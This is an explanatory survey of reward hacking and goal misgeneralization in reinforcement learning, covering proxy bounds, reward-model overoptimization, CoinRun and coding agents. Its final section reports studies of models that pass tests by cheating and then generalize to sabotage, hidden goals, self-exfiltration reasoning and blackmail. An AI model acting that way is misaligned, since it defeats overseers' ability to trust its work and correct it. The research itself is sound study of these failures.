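Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* how this can happen. A proxy is good or bad relative to some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the reference policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind, or the behaviour that produced the data for a learned reward. Among human drivers, high average speeds go with short commutes because people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Optimisation moves the policy to that rare situation, where the correlation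 no longer holds.

In their definition, a proxy correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is less strict than an earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any imperfect proxy is hackable. The new definition also gives a practical threshold, since a designer whose trained policy does worse than the reference could have used the reference instead.

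The definition leads to a limit on the damage. Let Z̃ be the proxy reward and Z the true reward, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Then write

Z̃ = r × Z + e

where e is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, e has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². For any new policy, averaging both sides over the states and actions that it visits gives

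average Z = (average Z̃ − average e) / r.

The new policy can make e large on average only by spending more time where e is high. To measure how far its visits have moved, let μ be the share of a policy's discounted visits that go to each combination of state and action. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = sum over all states and actions of (μ_new − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, then implies that the average of e is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Substituting this gives the bound:

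true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Gains in proxy and true reward are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy with χ² = 1 must gain at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 on the true reward. For a second policy that gains 1.5 on the proxy with χ² = 9, the lower bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, or about −0.4. The second policy may therefore earn less true reward than the reference policy, even though it gains more on the proxy than the first.

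Because χ² divides by μ_ref, it grows quickly when a policy spends much more time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some situation, raising that to 2% adds only 0.01 to χ², while raising it to 50% adds 24. The bound doesn't cover a policy that visits situations the reference policy never visits.

A designer would have to know r to apply the bound exactly, and that requires some knowledge of the true reward. The bound can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a policy could improve both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound can't guarantee any improvement.

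### Penalising a change in the states visited

The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with √χ². Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it applies to changes in the policy's action probabilities. In tasks with many steps, a tiny change in those probabilities can lead to very different states.

Suppose a robot works at the top of a staircase that it can go down but not climb. At each step, the reference policy has a 1% chance of going down, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The two policies choose almost the same actions, but over 100 steps the robot's expected share of time at the bottom rises from 37% to 57%. A penalty based on differences in the states visited would reflect this change much better than one based on differences in actions.

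The same effect occurs in the insulin simulator. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy looks similar to it at each decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the reference.

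The distinction disappears for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, because its answer doesn't affect the next prompt. It can matter again when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

A realistic simulator has too many states to count, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does, and subtract a corresponding penalty from the reward.

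They tested the method in versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators, with a language model, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, so the robot gets proxy reward without watering them. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ².

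| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
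| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its reference. For insulin, penalising both states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while penalising actions alone achieved none. In the epidemic simulator, the better penalty prevented reward hacking but achieved only about 11% of the possible improvement, leaving the policy close to a mediocre reference.

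These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because they use the strength that gave the best true score. A designer who can't measure the true score has to guess the strength. In the traffic simulator, reducing the best penalty on states and actions to a quarter of its strength brought the score back down to about −54 thousand.

The choice of χ² also made some difference. Language-model training usually penalizes the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce each of its outputs. For an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is 6.9, while χ² uses the full factor of 1,000 and so discourages bizarre answers more strongly. The language model scored 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with χ². In a separate comparison with the reference model's answers, one of the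 five KL-trained models won 12% of the time, while all five χ²-trained models won at least 52%.

A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This method resembles the cautious planner that kept Alice's robot out of the lava.

### Over-optimising a reward model

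Much of the interest in these penalties comes from language models trained with reward models fitted to people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far such training can go before the answers get worse.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

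As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, and falls to 1.02 for the best of a million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

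The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of an answer's true quality, stronger selection would still improve the answers, but by less than the proxy score suggests, as with the 100 policies of varying quality. The errors must therefore take some other form, perhaps being larger for unusual answers, as the simulator's were for the strange policies.

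Larger reward models and more data both produced higher peak gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This result contrasts with Pan and colleagues' traffic networks, but it comes from only two model sizes.

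In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this could depend on the training settings, but it suggests that some of the benefit of the penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test might also come from training for less time.

The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

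The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Their theory treats each answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution, as in the example of the 100 policies. They tested the part of the theory about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

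The rule implies that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, and the gain by only about 22%. The allowed divergence should also grow with log M. Faster growth is likely to make the language model over-optimise, while slower growth leaves some of the information in the data unused.

### Whether caution can backfire

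All these penalties are based on the assumption that staying close to a reference makes hacking less likely. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026), a workshop paper, reported the opposite. The researchers trained a language model with 14 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used DPO on a fixed set of preferences, at three values of β, the conservatism setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. In the second stage, the model wrote answers to school mathematics problems and was trained on the average score from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. The true objective was the share of correct answers.

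They measured damage by how far the proxy score outgrew the true score, added up over the second stage:

| Conservatism, β | Total damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves the second stage fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models. The three reward models disagreed more about the more conservative models' answers, but the variety of word choices, measured by entropy, was almost identical at all three levels of conservatism. The paper's own proof also shows entropy rising as training becomes more conservative (higher β), the opposite of what they suggest.

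The damage figures are weak evidence too. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. Each score is divided by its starting value, and in the least conservative run the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests a starting value was close to zero. The total counts only the times when the proxy was ahead, although the gap was negative for most of training. The experiment also used β to set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the first stage may not have caused the difference.

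The general worry is still reasonable, because Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires a proxy that correlates well with the true reward under the reference policy. If the first stage produces a new reference policy whose answers the reward models score inaccurately, staying close to that policy offers little protection.

### Rejecting experience that leads to hacking

A penalty that holds the policy near a reference can also prevent real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, control what the agent learns from instead. Their method, MCVL, works with algorithms that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. It needs a seed dataset of experience that contains no hacking, from which the agent first learns a reward model and estimates of future return. It then checks new experience as follows:

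1. The agent takes an action and receives a reward. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience as usual.
2. If the reward is surprising, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new experience.
3. It runs both copies and scores their behaviour with the agent's current reward model and return estimates.
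4. It stores the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

In one grid world, the agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down, and the designer wants the box to go up. The seed data come from a safe version of this world. The full version adds a cell that gives 5 points, but an agent that keeps returning to it also keeps pushing the box down. A copy of the agent that trains on this reward starts to seek out the cell. The current reward model still rewards moving the box up, so it gives that copy a lower score, and the program discards the experience.

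The program must train the copies long enough to change their behaviour. Comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time one update visibly changed the policy, the agent's own estimates already favoured the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with planted false rewards, such as a hidden button worth 50 points, running each experiment ten times. Ordinary agents hacked the rewards, while agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. For the robots, the seed data came from random movements in the full environment, which were unlikely to trigger the hack. For the grid worlds, it came from a safe version with the exploit removed, so someone had to know about the exploit in advance.

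The seed data may account for much of the success. When the researchers removed the check and trained the agent on a frozen reward model learned from the seed data, the agent still did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check mattered where that reward model was wrong. In one such task, an agent could take a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor was absent, and it learned to do so without the check.

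MCVL also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Except in one test with the box, the program ran the two copies in the true environment or a correct model of it, which would be difficult with a real robot. In a simulated tomato world where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when this model tracked the tomatoes' actual state.

The researchers also compared their method with a penalty like that of Laidlaw and colleagues. For each run in the grid worlds, they calculated whether any penalty strength would rank the correct policy above both the hacking policy and the safe starting policy. In a world with rocks and diamonds, no strength worked in any run. In the others, the share of runs with a suitable strength ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the world and the calculation. They didn't train policies with the penalty, so the comparison tests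 only how the penalty ranks policies. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tomato world, the reference policy was trained on the true reward and then given 10% random actions, so it was already close to good behaviour. The penalty is less useful when the best policy is far from the reference.

MCVL would probably not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling the lagoon. The game awards points for targets from the beginning, so even with seed data from sensible races, the reward model would learn that targets are worth points and score the circling highly. Opryshko and colleagues therefore recommend combining the method with better reward design, including potential-based shaping.

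## A game agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

The CoastRunners boat circled a lagoon because its reward function gave points for hitting targets. In another game, CoinRun, the reward function gave points for exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent still learned to do something else.

CoinRun is a simple platform game. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on any number of different ones.

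### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels. Its only reward was 10 points for the coin, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

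An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a count of collected coins can mislead. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeats the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

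Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Agents ran past the coin much less often when 2% of levels had random coins, and less often still when the share was larger. Those few levels have little effect on the average return. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits a moved coin 55% of the time, it loses an average of at most 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level, out of a possible 10.

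The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future return and guides changes to the policy. Across 950 game images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the policy ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to go right, so an engineer using the critic's estimates to predict the policy's behavior would have been wrong.

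Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was reacting in fixed ways to whatever was in front of it. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path leading to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered until it met a memorised route. The calculation is impractical in a game as complex as CoinRun.

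### Why the reward function was not at fault

In the training levels, the coin lay next to the end wall. A reward of 10 for reaching the wall would have given almost the same return as the actual reward of 10 for the coin, so further training on those levels could not teach the agent which one earned the reward. Observers of the two-button robot faced a similar ambiguity, but they had to guess the reward from behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent received the true reward and still learned the wrong goal.

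The original reward function also works correctly in the new levels, where an agent that runs past the coin scores 0. Langosco and colleagues point out that this distinguishes the failure from reward hacking, in which the score stays high. Rewriting CoinRun's reward function would not have helped, because the training lacked levels in which the coin and the wall were in different places.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, which depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to detect or that give more frequent feedback. Running right, for example, doesn't require an agent to recognise a coin.

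Two of their other experiments show different kinds of ambiguity. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training made colour more important than shape. In the other, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

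### How many levels an agent needs

Researchers first used CoinRun to study a more ordinary kind of overfitting. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They compared a small image-processing network with a deeper one. The table gives the share of levels the agents solved.

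| Number of training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels had largely memorised them. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels before it did nearly as well on new levels as on its training levels. In a separate maze game, agents could see only their immediate surroundings and needed about 64,000 levels.

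Simpler tasks need far less variety in training. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box. They varied the number of training set-ups, each with the box in a different place. On 100 new set-ups, the average return was −101 after training on one set-up, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after a hundred. When they added four more boxes and told the arm which one to hit, even 100 training set-ups left a gap between training and test returns.

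They also tested whether a policy would memorise errors in its reward. They divided the states into three groups and multiplied the reward in some groups by a random number between −1 and 1 that differed between set-ups. A policy trained in a single set-up learned the corrupted reward, while one trained in 100 mostly learned the true reward, unless the corruption was too widespread. Varied training can therefore average out errors that differ between set-ups, but not an error that is always the same, such as the points for targets in CoastRunners.

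Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, using a network similar to Cobbe and colleagues' deeper one. The agent would probably have done very well on Cobbe and colleagues' test, because the new levels there also had the coin at the far right. The training levels varied only in their platforms and monsters, and the coin was always next to the wall.

### Habits that make irrelevant features predictive

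CoinRun's level generator tied the coin to the wall, but an agent can also create a misleading link through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. One of their examples is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that tells it which goal to reach. The right goal earns 1 point, the wrong one costs 1 point, and every step costs 0.1. The agent always knows its location and can remember what it has seen. The trouble develops in four steps:

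1. Early in training, the agent tries many routes. It can be in the upper or lower part of the maze after either signal, so it has to remember the signal to predict which goal will earn the point.
2. It finds a shortest route to each goal. After a green signal it goes up immediately, and after a purple one it goes down.
3. Almost all its new experience now links the upper route with green and the lower route with purple. Location alone predicts the reward, so the network can stop using the signal without losing any return.
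4. The researchers add a patch of ice that makes the agent slide from one route to the other. An agent that saw green is now on the lower route, and it heads for the purple goal.

The formal definition of a confounded policy compares what the agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Under the trained policy, the agent arrives at the green goal only after a green signal, so the reward there is always +1. If someone put the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1. A policy is confounded when these two predictions differ for the features its network uses.

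Suau and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. PPO learns only from the current policy's experience, and its return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the policy settled on its two routes. DQN also learns from stored experience, including that of earlier policies. It handled the ice when it stored 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only 10,000, because recent experience soon filled the smaller store.

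A little varied experience is enough to make the shortcut unreliable. Suppose 90% of the stored episodes follow the two habitual routes and 10% use either route at random. An agent on the upper route has then seen green 95% of the time, so relying on location leads to the wrong goal in one case out of 20, and the agent again does better by remembering the signal. In the experiments, PPO coped with the ice after training with 20% of its actions replaced by random ones.

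Random actions didn't solve a second task, in which the agent picks up a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the other end. In the test, the agent started near the door without the key and behaved as if it had it. Random actions probably failed because they rarely take an agent to the door without the key.

Inspecting the training levels wouldn't reveal this fault, because the original maze allowed every situation that the agent later got wrong, and the agent had met such situations before its habits formed. The experiments used only tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere, but *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five other studies that report evidence of it. In some earlier work, agents had relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to decide what to do next.

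### Finding blind spots with human feedback

A simulator can also leave out a feature the agent needs to act correctly. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving simulator without ambulances. A car trained in it can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. They define a blind spot as a simulator state that matches several real situations, where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them.

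Their method looks for blind spots with a limited amount of human feedback:

1. A person watches the agent in the target environment and stops it when it does something unacceptable. Alternatively, the person demonstrates the task, and the program notes where the agent would have acted differently.
2. The program combines the feedback for each simulator state. One unacceptable action is enough to make a state a blind spot, but many acceptable ones don't prove that it is safe, because a dangerous situation may look the same.
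3. A classifier learns to predict blind spots in states that nobody has checked. This works only if blind spots go with something the agent can detect. For example, the car may not recognise an ambulance but may still register a large vehicle.
4. When the agent later reaches a likely blind spot, it asks a person what to do.

In one test, a simulated bird had to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but it couldn't see what a pipe was made of. It lost 100 points for flying high near copper. A program stood in for the human and objected only to serious mistakes.

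| Source of the blind-spot predictions | Average reward | How often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, then a review of the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| None, agent always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best, although the agent still did far worse than with constant help. Adding a review to the demonstrations made the result worse than never asking for help. The demonstrator flew low from the start, so the review covered only the agent's first few differences from the demonstrator, which were harmless. The classifier marked those states as safe, and the agent then flew high without asking for help.

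Someone correcting the CoinRun agent would almost immediately notice it running past the coin, but only in a level where the coin had been moved. Blind-spot discovery therefore needs supervised trials in the target environment, where mistakes can be harmful, and it can reveal only the problems that occur in those trials.

### Whether varied levels are enough

Variety in training can work even if it covers only part of the range the agent will meet. In another replication of the CoinRun experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, then placed the cheese at random within a growing region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until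 the region was quite large.

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which ambiguity to remove. Randomising a simulator's physics has the same limitation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports the strongest recent result, using a method that searches for the revealing levels itself. It selects training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return.

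Suppose the cheese is in the corner of 99.9% of mazes and is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, so ordinary training could easily produce this policy. But in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, the regret is close to 1. A program that keeps choosing high-regret mazes will give the mouse more and more of these mazes until it learns to go to the cheese.

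The paper proves both halves of this argument for returns between 0 and 1. Suppose training ends with an average return within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of the levels distinguish the true goal from its look-alike, the policy may pursue the look-alike. The second proof shows that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has an average return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. This proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level.

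The researchers tested this in three grid worlds, with revealing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to work in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun doesn't hold in general. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The best method also edited high-regret levels to create similar ones. When given the exact regret, it was highly robust in all three worlds, even at 0.001%.

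Exact regret was available only because a program could solve these small mazes. A practical method has to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This estimate failed in a version of the keys-and-chests task because the agent rarely did well by chance in the revealing levels. Its best return there was low, so its estimated regret was small. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

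Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify difficult levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Agents trained using their new estimate do better in new levels, but this doesn't establish whether the estimate would find the rare levels that expose a wrong goal.

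With regret-based training, designers no longer need to suspect in advance that the agent is following the wall instead of the coin. They still need a generator that can produce levels where the coin is away from the wall, and a reward function that is correct in those levels. If the program can neither sample nor create such levels, training cannot reveal the mistake.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

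Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

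The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so a rule of thumb from one experiment may fail in another. The agents also kept their preferences from the first stage through the second.

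Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises these values until the object's total reaches a target, and the more noticeable feature gets more of the increase. Suppose the target is 4 and shape gains three times as much as colour. Training on a blue cross gives blue a value of 1 and the cross a value of 3. If the agent then trains on a red cross, that object already has a value of 3, so training adds only 1 more point, with 0.25 going to red and 0.75 to the cross.

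The agent now values blue more than red, although it trained on red most recently. If offered a blue ring and a red ring, it would choose the blue one with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.75), or about 68%. The real agents likewise valued a new feature much less if the new goal shared its other feature with the old one.

The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiments used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The model also starts from a list of ten colours and shapes, and in a more realistic environment someone would first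 have to work out which features to include.

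## Coding agents that learn to pass tests without solving the task

Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training through the second. Developers of coding agents face a more serious version of this problem. A language model that learns to cheat in one programming environment may cheat only there, or it may carry the habit into other work.

### Tests as the reward, sandbox as the simulator

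A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. To train one by reinforcement learning, developers give it a task, such as a bug to fix, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where mistakes do no damage. When the agent finishes, a program runs a set of tests and turns the result into a reward.

In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model attempts each task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the others:

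advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If four attempts pass, each has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 2.65. So if a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly and only one attempt passes, by cheating, training reinforces that cheat more than twice as strongly as each of four honest solutions to an easier task.

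Tests are a proxy reward for what the developer wants, which is a program that works for its users. They check only some cases, and an agent may pass them by memorising the expected answers or weakening the tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models looked for such shortcuts in 1,860 tasks without seeing the grading code. They found shortcuts in 409 of the tasks (22%). The models were told to cheat, so this figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often an agent would exploit them unasked.

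A coding agent's sandbox serves as its simulator, and it can contain things that a real job would not. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that were supposed to fix bugs in real software but found information about later versions in the project's stored history. A programmer can't do this with a new bug, because nobody has fixed it yet. The agents exploited an error in the sandbox, much as a walking policy exploits a simulated floor that absorbs too much energy.

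### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether learning to hack rewards leads a model to misbehave in other ways. They started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, chosen because they were vulnerable to those hacks.

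The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, although no reward had encouraged this. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-intentioned while hiding something else. When it had to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

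Ordinary safety training, which used conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Three remedies did better:

- preventing the model from hacking during training
- using more varied situations in the safety training
- telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting.

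When the training prompt permitted hacking, a method called inoculation prompting, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time in training, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules in general, while cheating with permission teaches it only a way to pass tests. If so, how far the misbehaviour spreads depends on how the model interprets the hack, as well as on what earned the reward.

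Permission to reward hack may have to be given in the prompt to prevent wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to give it beforehand, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model was then trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

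MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to hack, but not how often models learn to hack in ordinary training, because they gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose the environments. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that open models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under many variations of reinforcement learning, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. Stronger models may find exploits without such help.

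Models can also learn reward hacking by imitation. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, researchers trained models to copy examples of low-stakes hacking. The models then hacked a chess game, and some gave harmful answers, including one about secretly copying the model's own weights to avoid deletion. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar experiment with 8,993 invented tasks. Training on hacks that did minor harm led to many more hacks that did serious harm.

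Agents can also learn to cheat from what they read while working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record the first time. Exposure more than doubled the rate, but some agents cheated without an example to follow.

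### Training on cases that resemble the test

Good behaviour learned in one environment may also fail to transfer to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer. The tests concern ethics rather than coding, but they raise the same question about transfer.

Researchers at Anthropic first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always refused to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

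Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on similar cases and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

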